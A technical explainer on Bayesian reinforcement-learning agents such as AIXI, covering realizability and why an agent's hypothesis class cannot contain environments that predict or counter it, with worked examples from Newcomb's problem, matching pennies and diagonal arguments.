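# Why a Bayesian agent's hypothesis class cannot contain environments that predict it

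## Bayesian agents, hypothesis classes and predictors

A Bayesian agent starts with a fixed class of hypotheses about its environment and assigns each one a probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Theorists use it as an idealized model of learning because they can prove a good deal about it while assuming little about the environment. They do have to assume that the class contains the true environment. This assumption is harder to justify when the environment includes something that predicts the agent's actions and reacts to them, such as an opponent who has the agent's code or a second copy of the agent.

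### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis (2016), describes it in a very general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. For a robot, the actions are motor commands and network packets, the observations are data from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

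A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after every history and action. Both rules also cover histories that will never occur. An environment does not assign probabilities to the agent's actions.

The agent aims for a high *value*, the expected sum of its future rewards. Leike keeps each reward between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight, so the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends.

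Leike calls this arrangement dualistic because the agent and environment interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. It fits a program that plays chess or Go, but it fits a robot less well because the robot's computer is part of the physical world the robot is trying to learn about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment, contrasts such an agent with a man playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

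### Prior, posterior and mixture

The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments to which the agent gives positive probability before it has seen anything. That first assignment of probabilities is the *prior*. Write w(ν) for the prior weight of an environment ν, and ν(data) for the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards received so far, taking the agent's actions as given. The *Bayes mixture*, ξ, is the weighted average of the whole class:

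ξ(data) = sum over all ν in the class of w(ν) × ν(data)

The *posterior* is the set of weights after the data have come in:

w(ν | data) = w(ν) × ν(data) / ξ(data)

An agent faces a machine with two buttons and has two hypotheses about it. Under both, the right button gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise nothing. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 under the "generous" hypothesis and 0.3 under the "stingy" one, and otherwise nothing. The prior is 1/4 for generous and 3/4 for stingy. Before the first press, the mixture's probability that the left button gives a reward is 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.3 = 0.45.

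The agent presses left and gets a reward. The generous hypothesis contributed 0.225 of the 0.45 probability of that reward, so its weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability of a reward on the next left press becomes 0.6. If the press had produced no reward, the weight of the generous hypothesis would have dropped to about 0.05. Pressing right would have changed neither weight, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about that button.

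A Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent observes. The agent can therefore shift its confidence among the hypotheses in its class, but it can't add new ones.

### AIXI

The best-known agent with a very large class is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its class contains every *lower semicomputable* environment (defined exactly below), which roughly means every environment that some computer program can generate, using coin flips for any randomness. Some of those programs stop producing output partway through, so in AIXI's theory the probabilities in a hypothesis can add up to less than one.

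AIXI's prior favours short programs. An environment whose shortest description takes K bits gets a weight proportional to 2^−K, so each further bit halves the weight, and twenty further bits divide it by about a million. Every environment in the class gets a positive weight, however long its program. The lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can run any program, so there is a family of AIXIs, with at least one for each machine.

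To choose an action, AIXI searches a tree of every action it could take and every observation and reward that might follow, alternating between the two out to its planning horizon. It calculates values from the end of the tree back to the present, averaging over the environment's responses with the mixture's probabilities and choosing the best of its own actions at each step. It then performs the first action of the best plan, receives the actual response and searches again. The calculation treats AIXI's later actions as choices still to be made, so AIXI has no hypothesis about what it will do.

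Nobody can run AIXI, and Leike treats it as a description of strong AI that leaves out the computational details, not as a plan for building one. AIXI is attractive for theory because its hypothesis class is so large. Leike points out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. On that view, assuming that the class contains the true environment is a very weak assumption.

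### Three levels of computability

Whether an environment belongs to AIXI's class depends on how hard it is to compute, and "incomputable" covers several levels of difficulty. The definitions here follow *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which uses "estimable" for the first level, where most authors use "computable".

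A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any precision you ask for and then stop. Every probability in the two-button machine is computable.

A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates of its value that never decrease and that approach the true value, with no way to tell how much further they have to go. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, on which AIXI's prior is based. It gives a string of symbols the probability that a universal machine, running on random bits as its program, prints something that begins with that string. You can approximate this probability by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to the total once it has printed the string. The total never goes down, but a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print the string later, so you can't tell how much further the total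 will rise.

A quantity is *limit computable* if a program's estimates of it converge on the true value, though they may move up and down on the way and nothing signals when they have settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give a provisional answer. They construct a limit computable agent whose expected reward always comes within a chosen margin ε of the best that AIXI's mixture allows, and they show that AIXI itself is not limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and no finite amount of approximation can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference. An agent that only has to come within ε of the best value doesn't need to make that distinction.

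Each level includes the one before it. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate an ideal above that level, and such an ideal would not give practical research a goal to work toward.

### What realizability buys

An environment is *realizable* for an agent if it is in the agent's hypothesis class. Suppose the true environment μ is there, with prior weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is w × μ(data). Therefore

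ξ(data) ≥ w × μ(data)

for every possible run of data, of any length. Most of the guarantees for Bayesian agents rest on this one line.

For example, when the true environment is deterministic, μ gives probability 1 to what happens, so ξ(data) never falls below w. Suppose the agent always forecasts the observation with the highest probability under the mixture. Whenever it is wrong, the observation that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(data) falls by at least half. The agent therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong forecasts over all time. If the prior weight w is 1/1,024, it makes at most ten.

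In a random environment every forecaster keeps making errors, but its probabilities can become accurate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under a condition this bound guarantees, the mixture's probabilities for all future events approach the true ones, except on a set of histories with probability zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the result holds even where the future differs from the past. It doesn't require the usual assumptions that the environment is stationary or that its distant history stops affecting it, so it is attractive for settings in which other agents are also learning.

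The inequality holds for every hypothesis in the class, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. The log-probability that the mixture assigns to the data is never more than log(1/w) below that of an expert with weight w. Staying within this bound amounts to learning the truth only if one of the experts is correct, which is what realizability assumes.

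The convergence holds only along the path that the agent's own policy produces, since that policy generates the data. In the two-button example, an agent that looks only one step ahead values left at 0.45 and right at 0.5, so it presses right. It learns nothing about left from this, so the weights stay at 1/4 and 3/4 and it keeps pressing right forever. If the generous hypothesis is true, the agent misses out on an average reward of 0.4 at every step, even though its probabilities for everything it actually sees are exactly correct.

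A more far-sighted agent would try the left button, because what it might learn could increase its reward for a long time. Bayesian agents do explore when their prior makes it look worthwhile, but in broad classes they don't explore thoroughly. Leike therefore guarantees only that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows, which may be well below the best value available. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong indefinitely.

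### Environments that predict the agent

A *predictor environment* computes the agent's policy or beliefs and responds based on the result.

**Newcomb's problem**, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both. Beforehand, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it expects one-boxing. When the prediction is right, an agent that one-boxes gets 1,000,000 dollars and an agent that takes both gets 1,000. Yet the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, and whatever they are, both boxes together hold 1,000 dollars more than the opaque box alone.

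In **matching pennies**, two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. The agent wins if the coins match, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the opponent has the agent's program and history. It runs the program to find the agent's next move and plays the opposite, so a deterministic agent loses every round. Such an opponent is a *countering environment*, one that does the opposite of what the agent expects or rewards the action the agent does not take. Learning doesn't help, because the opponent's computation includes whatever the agent learns from its losses. The agent can break even on average by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, provided it uses random bits that the opponent cannot reproduce. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem with a road still under construction. You have to map its final route, but the builders will look at your map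 and build the road to make it wrong.

**A copy in a prisoner's dilemma** runs the agent's own program on the same inputs, though it is not a predictor in the everyday sense. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the program is deterministic, both players always make the same move, so the outcomes with 5 and 0 never occur. Meulemans and colleagues use this case to distinguish two accounts of rational choice. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence for, and it recommends cooperation because cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates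 too. As a less exotic example, Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems that are instances of the same base model.

Given the agent's code, a programmer could write any of these environments as a short program that calls the agent's program, but it is less clear whether the agent has a hypothesis for them. The environment is about as hard to compute as the agent it calls, and the agent computes with its whole class of hypotheses at once, which may make it harder to compute than any one of them. Leike observes that AIXI is incomputable but assumes a computable environment, so that environment cannot contain another AIXI. Enlarging the class is not a simple fix, because a different class makes a different agent, and the predictor then has a different program to run. Wyeth and colleagues trace the same regress in game theory, where each player needs beliefs about opponents whose strategies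 depend on their reasoning about that player. For anyone who has to specify or judge a Bayesian agent, the question is whether its class contains the environment that predicts it and, if not, what the agent will do and what could replace the class.

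## Writing a predictor as an environment

To find out whether a class contains a predictor, you first have to write the predictor in the form that the agent's hypotheses take. In AIXI's class, each environment is a function

ν(response | history, action)

with no input for the policy that selected the action. Suppose one agent presses the left button with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, and both happen to press it. If their histories are the same, an environment of this form gives both agents the same distribution of responses. Such a model is *action-conditioned*: it predicts the responses to actions but not the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that AIXI, as a dualist, takes it for granted that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

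### Newcomb's problem for AIXI

For any fixed deterministic policy, the predictor in Newcomb's problem behaves like one of two simple environments. The box is full if the policy is to one-box and empty if the policy is to take both boxes.

| Environment | Payoff for one-boxing | Payoff for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| "Box full" | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| "Box empty" | 0 | 1,000 |

Both are short programs in AIXI's class. If the agent gives probability p to "box full" and the rest to "box empty", its expected payoffs are

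one-boxing: p × 1,000,000

two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every p, and the calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy. At p = 0.99, the expected payoffs are 990,000 for one-boxing and 991,000 for two-boxing. At p = 0.01, they are 10,000 and 11,000. So the agent takes both boxes and gets only 1,000, because the predictor ran the agent's program beforehand and left the other box empty.

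Causal decision theory gives the same answer, although nobody programmed AIXI to follow it. It follows from how the mixture forecasts the next response:

ξ(response | history, action) = sum over ν of w(ν | history) × ν(response | history, action)

The weights depend only on the history, so considering a different action changes the column of the table but doesn't move any weight between the rows. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines causal choice over many steps with a formula of the same form, with a hidden state of the world in place of the hypothesis. In the box example, the hidden state is what's in the box. An evidential agent would instead use w(ν | history, action), so one-boxing would raise its probability that the box is full.

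But AIXI's class also contains a "responsive" environment, which pays 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. Its program sets the box's contents after reading the action, which the action-conditioned form allows. If this environment has weight s, two-boxing gains 1,000 with probability 1 − s and loses 999,000 with probability s, so the agent one-boxes once s exceeds one in a thousand. If the agent has good evidence that sealed boxes keep their contents, the responsive program would have to be longer, because it must make an exception for this box. Ten extra bits would reduce its weight to about 1/1,024 of the weight of the programs without the exception, just below the threshold. So AIXI two-boxes for every p only if it is nearly certain that the contents can't change.

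Everitt and colleagues find the same gap in Savage's decision theory, which assigns each action its own probability distribution over outcomes. Newcomb's problem doesn't determine which distribution to use. The agent two-boxes if you use causal probabilities and one-boxes if you use evidential ones.

How the reward is calculated can also determine whether the agent one-boxes. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the action and scores it by the expected payoff given that action, one-boxing scores 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. Even an agent that uses causal decision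 theory then one-boxes, because its action causes the score.

### When the predictor goes by past choices

If the game repeats, a predictor can fill the opaque box if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. This predictor needs only the history, not the agent's program, and an action-conditioned environment may depend on the full history. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, for example, allows this dependence and makes no assumption about underlying states.

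One-boxing costs 1,000 in this round and adds 1,000,000 in the next. An agent that believes this hypothesis one-boxes as long as it values a reward in the next round at more than a thousandth of a reward now. If it knows which round is the last, it takes both boxes in that round and collects 1,001,000. This is ordinary causal reasoning, since the choice in one round affects the box in the next.

If the predictor instead reruns the agent's program each round, the agent finds the box full whenever it one-boxes and empty whenever it two-boxes. Each round doubles the weight of this responsive environment relative to one that fills the box on the toss of a fair coin, so a relative weight that starts at one in a million passes one in a thousand after ten rounds. But if the agent always takes both boxes, it only sees the box empty, and "box always empty" predicts that just as well. The agent has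 to vary its choices to learn that the contents depend on them.

### Membership depends on behaviour

Whether an environment belongs to the class depends only on the probabilities it gives, not on how a program computes them. Write μ(π, history, action) for a predictor's response to an agent with policy π. Once you fix π, only the history and action remain as inputs:

μ_π(history, action)

If some program in the class computes μ_π, the environment is realizable for that agent, even if the program contains no copy of the agent and predicts nothing. For example, if an agent always two-boxes, a program that always leaves the box empty computes μ_π, and the agent will forecast its payoffs perfectly.

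The match holds for one policy at a time. If a programmer replaces the two-boxing policy with a one-boxing policy, μ_π becomes "box full" and the old hypothesis fails immediately. Learning doesn't count as a change of policy, because the policy already specifies what the agent does after every history. If an agent two-boxes for fifty rounds and then switches, a matching program has to reproduce the switch, so μ_π can be about as hard to compute as the agent itself.

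A predictor can even distinguish between agents that always act alike. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) constructs an environment that begins by simulating what the agent would do if it had just taken action b. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take action a and 0 otherwise, then gives no further reward. Suppose one agent always takes a, and another takes a unless it has just taken b, in which case it takes b again. Neither ever takes b, so they behave identically, but the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0. No single action-conditioned environment can do this, because it would have to treat the two agents alike.

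Rewinding an ordinary environment to see what the agent does on another path wouldn't reproduce the effect either. As Alexander and colleagues point out, the agent would remember the first path and might act differently on the second.

### Giving the policy to the environment

The direct remedy is a *policy-dependent* model, in which the environment's response depends on the agent's policy as well as the history and action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. The careful days may well look better, with far fewer accidents and only slightly longer travel times. But once other drivers know that a whole fleet is careful, they cut in front of its cars, which then lose much more time than the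 experiment suggested. The policy changes how other drivers treat a car, whatever the car does on a given day.

Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs and a predictor that responds to probabilities. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the opaque box holds 10 with probability q and otherwise nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. Then

expected reward for one-boxing: 10q

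expected reward for two-boxing: 10q + 5

average reward of the policy: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

For any given q, two-boxing is better by 5. But the average rises with q, so the best policy is to one-box every time. An action-conditioned model can't represent both facts because it has no q.

With an action-conditioned model, a policy's expected reward in a single decision is the average of its actions' rewards, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. This fails once the environment's response depends on the policy. In the standard problem *Death in Damascus*, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Bell and colleagues set the reward for surviving at 10. An agent that stays with probability q gets 20q(1 − q) on average, which is 5 at q = 1/2 and zero for either deterministic policy.

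The usual planning methods also fail. Bell and colleagues show that the Bellman equation, which lets a planner build the best policy from the best action at each step, doesn't hold even for their version of Newcomb's problem, so the agent has to compare whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes another approach to small problems of this kind, using sets of environments as hypotheses.

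Standard learning agents don't compare whole policies, and Alexander and colleagues measured how well such agents do when the environment simulates them. A button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent's reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for ignoring it. In the other rounds the agent's action has no effect. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing averages −0.5 per round and never pushing averages +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four standard algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24. Each push brings a reward, and nothing the agent observes connects pushing with its losses in the rounds without a button.

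### Predicting the agent's own actions

A *joint model* also gives probabilities to the agent's actions. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a universe, since it covers both the agent and its surroundings, and they use it to explain how copies of an agent might cooperate. Wyeth and Hutter define "joint AIXI", which replaces AIXI's mixture with one over joint models. When it considers an action, it reweights its hypotheses:

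w(ν | history, action) is proportional to w(ν | history) × ν(action | history)

Hypotheses that gave the action a high probability gain weight. Everitt and colleagues calculate the effect in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. Before the choice, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The model gives one-boxing a probability of 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the expected payoff is 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The agent would still one-box if the predictor were right just over 50.05 percent of the time.

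If every hypothesis gives the action the same probability, that factor cancels and the calculation reduces to AIXI's. So the joint model changes the decision only when its hypotheses give the action different probabilities. It must also give every available action a positive probability, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined, so an agent that is certain it will two-box has no conditional expectation for one-boxing.

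Joint models can be worse at learning. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its actions may follow no pattern that any of them describes. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although AIXI's mixture includes the rule as a hypothesis and learns it. Rescaling the joint mixture so that its probabilities sum to one solves the problem for deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of those action sequences.

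### Sequential causal and evidential agents

An evidential agent that acts over several steps has to decide how much of its own behaviour to count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues model a world with a hidden state that may influence both the agent's actions and its observations. Their *action-evidential* agent updates on the past and the action it is about to take, while the *policy-evidential* agent also updates on everything it would do later. The causal agent updates only on the past. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has just one sequential version, because planned interventions give the agent no evidence about the hidden state.

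They compared the agents on several problems, with these results:

| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-boxes | one-boxes | one-boxes |
| Newcomb, with a contract on offer | signs, one-boxes | refuses, one-boxes | refuses, one-boxes |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look first | indifferent to looking, two-boxes | doesn't look, one-boxes | doesn't look, one-boxes |
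| Kitten | pets | doesn't pet | doesn't pet |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | sees doctor, pets | sees doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet |

The contract costs 300,000 and imposes a penalty of 2,000 for two-boxing. The causal agent buys it if the offer comes before the prediction, because signing at that point causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. The agent values signing and taking one box at 700,000, compared with 501,000 for refusing and taking both. The evidential agents won't look into the box because they know they would take both boxes after seeing its contents.

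In the kitten problem, half the population has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to an agent's utility and having the parasite subtracts 10. Petting doesn't cause infection, so the causal agent values petting at −4 and abstaining at −5. The evidential agent treats petting as evidence of infection, so it values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2. When a doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4, the policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as evidence that it is healthy and stays at home instead of seeing the doctor.

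Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much its agent earns. Causal agents earn less in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents earn less in the kitten problem, so neither theory is best in both. The causal agent's choices also depend on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. If you merge all the hidden states into one, the probabilities of actions and observations stay the same, but the causal agent now chooses as the action-evidential agent does. AIXI's choices change in a similar way when a single responsive environment replaces "box full" and "box empty". Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for making this division.

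### Rewards that depend on the agent's uncertainty

An agent with a joint model assigns a probability to its own next action, and a predictor might use that probability. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. He calls a decision bad if the agent's beliefs imply a higher expected reward for some other option, and proves that no way of deciding can guarantee good decisions in every problem.

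In the proof, an agent may take one of n opaque boxes. The agent is certain that a predictor knows its prior and data, and can therefore calculate the probability the agent gives to choosing each box. The predictor puts the reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. Such a box must exist because the probabilities add up to one. The agent can work out which box it is, but gives itself at most a 1/n chance of taking it. With ten boxes, the agent is at least 90 percent sure that it is about to make a bad decision. If it decides to take the box with the reward and comes to expect that it will, the predictor's rule selects another box.

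The theorem assumes the agent gives every option a positive probability. It nearly holds if the agent is almost certain about the predictor rather than fully certain.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's environments can't use the agent's probability of taking an action. The expected reward for an action is the same whether the agent was almost certain to take it or very unlikely to, so AIXI has no hypothesis for the predictor that causes the paradox. Hoang regards this as unrealistic, since others can analyze an agent that is part of the world.

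Hoang also works out when an agent with these conditional beliefs prefers to one-box. His predictor starts from the agent's prior, has all of the agent's data and perhaps more, and fills the box with a probability equal to its forecast of one-boxing. Let r and R be the amounts in the transparent and opaque boxes, p the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and σ² the variance it expects in the predictor's forecast. The agent prefers one-boxing exactly when

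r / R ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

The agent's preference depends on how much more the predictor knows about the agent's decision than the agent does. If the predictor knows nothing the agent doesn't, σ² is zero and the agent prefers two-boxing. With the standard amounts and p = 1/2, σ² has to be at least 0.00025 for the agent to prefer one-boxing, so a forecast that typically differs from the agent's own by 1.6 percentage points is enough.

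### Choosing the form

1. List everything the predictor uses. If it uses only past actions and observations, write an ordinary action-conditioned environment.
2. If it forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, an action-conditioned model will still do, as Bell and colleagues note. Decide explicitly whether to write one responsive environment or separate hypotheses for each prediction, because an AIXI-style agent one-boxes with the first and two-boxes with the second.
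3. Imagine two policies that produce the same actions in every situation they actually reach. If the predictor could treat them differently, use a policy-dependent model. Do the same if it responds to the probabilities with which the agent acts.
4. If the agent doesn't know the predictor's rule but its own choices are evidence about the response, use a joint model. Give every action a positive probability, and check for cases like the kitten, where the evidence leads the agent to turn down a free benefit.
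5. If the response depends on the agent's beliefs about its own choice, make those beliefs an explicit input to the environment. Hoang's theorem then applies, so don't require the agent to make the best choice by its own lights every time.

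## Proving that a predictor lies outside the class

Two arguments suggest that the agent's class doesn't contain a predictor written as an environment. They are easy to confuse because both use an environment that counters the agent. In the prediction argument, the environment contradicts the agent's forecast, and the proof shows that the class doesn't contain this environment. In the action argument, the environment rewards the action the agent doesn't take. This proof is weaker because it shows only that the agent can't simultaneously include the environment in its class, follow a deterministic policy and always act on its own beliefs.

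Both are *diagonal arguments*, which construct an object that differs from every item on a list and so can't be on the list.

### The prediction argument

Suppose that each observation is a single bit, and that a program can calculate the Bayes mixture's probability for the next bit. A countering environment can then ignore the agent's actions and repeat these steps:

1. Calculate the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
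2. Emit 1 if this probability is below 1/2, and otherwise emit 0.
3. Add the bit to the history.

The mixture gives each emitted bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first t bits a joint probability of at most 2^−t.

Suppose the class contains a hypothesis that predicts this sequence perfectly, with prior weight w. The mixture's probability for the data then never falls below w, by the inequality that makes realizability useful. If w = 1/8, a contradiction first appears after the fourth bit, when the mixture's probability is at most 1/16 but this hypothesis alone would contribute 1/8. If w is one in a million, it first appears after the twentieth bit. Every positive weight eventually leads to a contradiction, so the class doesn't contain the environment. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives essentially this construction.

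The missing sequence can be very simple. Suppose the class contains only "fair coin" and "always 1", each with weight 1/2. The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is 0.75, so the environment emits 0. Only "fair coin" survives, so every later forecast is 1/2 and the environment keeps emitting 0. The class has no hypothesis for a sequence of zeros. Adding "always 0", with weight 1/4 for each constant hypothesis and 1/2 for the coin, changes the mixture. The environment now emits 0, then 1, then 0 forever, and the new class lacks that sequence too.

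In a finite class, the agent can run out of hypotheses. If it starts with 1,024 deterministic hypotheses of equal weight, each bit eliminates at least half of those that remain. None are left after the eleventh bit, so updating by Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

No hypothesis in the class can predict this sequence steadily better than a coin, even imperfectly. For example, with w = 1/8, a hypothesis that gave every emitted bit a probability of 0.6 would contribute 1/8 × 0.6^t, which exceeds 2^−t from the twelfth bit on.

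A program can't always recognize an exact tie, so it can instead calculate the probability to within 0.05 and emit whichever bit the estimate makes less likely. Each emitted bit then has a mixture probability of at most 0.55. With w = 1/8, the contradiction still comes at the fourth bit, since 0.55⁴ is about 0.09, which is less than 1/8.

### The action argument

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B in every round and cares only about the next reward. It has two hypotheses. The countering environment gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent's policy does not take and 0 for the other. The rival hypothesis gives 0.3 for A and 0 for B. Let w be the current weight of the countering environment, so the rival has weight 1 − w.

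What the countering environment pays depends on the policy, so you have to check each deterministic policy against the beliefs that go with it:

| If the policy takes | Expected reward for A | Expected reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 × (1 − w) | w |
| B | w + 0.3 × (1 − w) | 0 |

Taking B is never consistent with the agent's beliefs, because A is then always worth more. Taking A is consistent only if 0.3 × (1 − w) is at least w, that is, if w is at most 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. At w = 0.2, A is worth 0.24 and B is worth 0.2, so the agent takes A without contradiction, even though its class contains the environment that counters it. At w = 0.5, B is worth more if the policy is to take A (0.5 against 0.15), and A is worth more if the policy is to take B (0.65 against 0), so no deterministic policy is consistent with the agent's beliefs.

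A low prior weight doesn't protect the agent for long. Suppose the countering environment is the true one and w starts at 0.2. The agent takes A and receives 0. The rival hypothesis predicted exactly 0.3, so its weight drops to zero and w jumps to 1. The change is gentler if the rival instead pays 1 with probability 0.3, because it then gives a reward of 0 a probability of 0.7:

new w = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.26

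This is already above the threshold. Starting from w = 0.05, it takes five zeros in a row to cross it.

The argument also applies to an agent that values future rewards. Once the agent is sure that it faces the countering environment, it expects its policy to earn nothing in any future round. Departing from the policy once would gain 1 and lose nothing later, so the policy isn't optimal according to the agent's own beliefs.

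The designer can exclude the countering environment from the class. The agent is then consistent, but if it meets that environment anyway, it may take A forever, expecting 0.3 on average and receiving 0. Or the designer can let the agent randomize, so that it values both actions equally. If the designer instead keeps the environment in the class and the policy deterministic, the agent repeatedly takes an action it believes is worse than the other. So the action argument doesn't strictly prove that the environment must be excluded, only that the designer must choose between exclusion, randomization and this lasting failure.

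### What the arguments assume

| Premise | Argument | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can calculate the mixture | Prediction | The countering sequence is still outside the class, but perhaps no program can produce it |
| The hypothesis predicts the sequence exactly | Prediction | The class may contain a "fair coin" hypothesis that is never refuted, though it forecasts nothing |
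| The policy is deterministic | Action | The agent can mix its actions so that neither looks better |
| The environment is free to counter the agent | Both | The contradiction disappears |

The proof that the class excludes the countering sequence does not assume that the mixture is computable. Computability matters because it makes the missing environment an ordinary program that somebody could write and run against the agent. If the mixture is incomputable, the class may still contain every environment the agent will meet in practice.

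To counter the agent, an environment needs enough computing power to work out what the agent will forecast or do, and it has to respond with the opposite. An environment that emits the bit with the higher probability under the mixture gives no contradiction, because the mixture's probability for the first t bits is then at least 2^−t, which is compatible with any weight up to 1. The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't counter the agent either, since it tries to predict correctly. The diagonal arguments don't determine whether such environments are in the class, so you have to check membership another way.

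### Why AIXI is outside its own class

AIXI's mixture isn't computable, so the prediction argument doesn't produce a program that counters AIXI. This leaves open how far outside AIXI's hypothesis class a countering environment would have to be.

Sterkenburg presents lower semicomputability as an attempt to avoid diagonal arguments, and a simpler case shows how this can be done. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that return a number for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every fₙ at input n, so no program can produce this list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs, because g can then run forever wherever fₙ(n) does. AIXI's class similarly admits hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than one, which allows it to contain its own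 mixture.

This works for the probability of a whole string, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can rise or fall even though the estimates never decrease. Suppose the current estimates are 0.40 for the string so far and 0.20 for the same string followed by a 1, so the forecast for a 1 is 0.5. If the first estimate later rises to 0.50 and the second stays the same, the forecast falls to 0.4.

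Leike and Hutter first proved that these forecasts are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If they were, a program could search for a run of 1s after which the mixture gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. It would find one, because "always 1" is in the class and the mixture learns it. The program outputs that run followed by a 0, then repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture should learn it. But the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2 just before every 0, so it never learns the sequence.

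AIXI's forecasts are only limit computable, so an environment that counters them needs limit computation, which is beyond AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI's actions are even harder to compute. If AIXI's class contained a deterministic environment in which the agent can type in any history and see what AIXI would do after it, you could calculate AIXI's action by raising a lower bound on the probability of each possible answer until one bound passed 1/2. This would make AIXI's policy computable, but it isn't even limit computable. So no environment in AIXI's class contains a full working AIXI. This result applies to AIXI's policy as a whole, and a simple program may still match a predictor's responses in the situations that actually arise.

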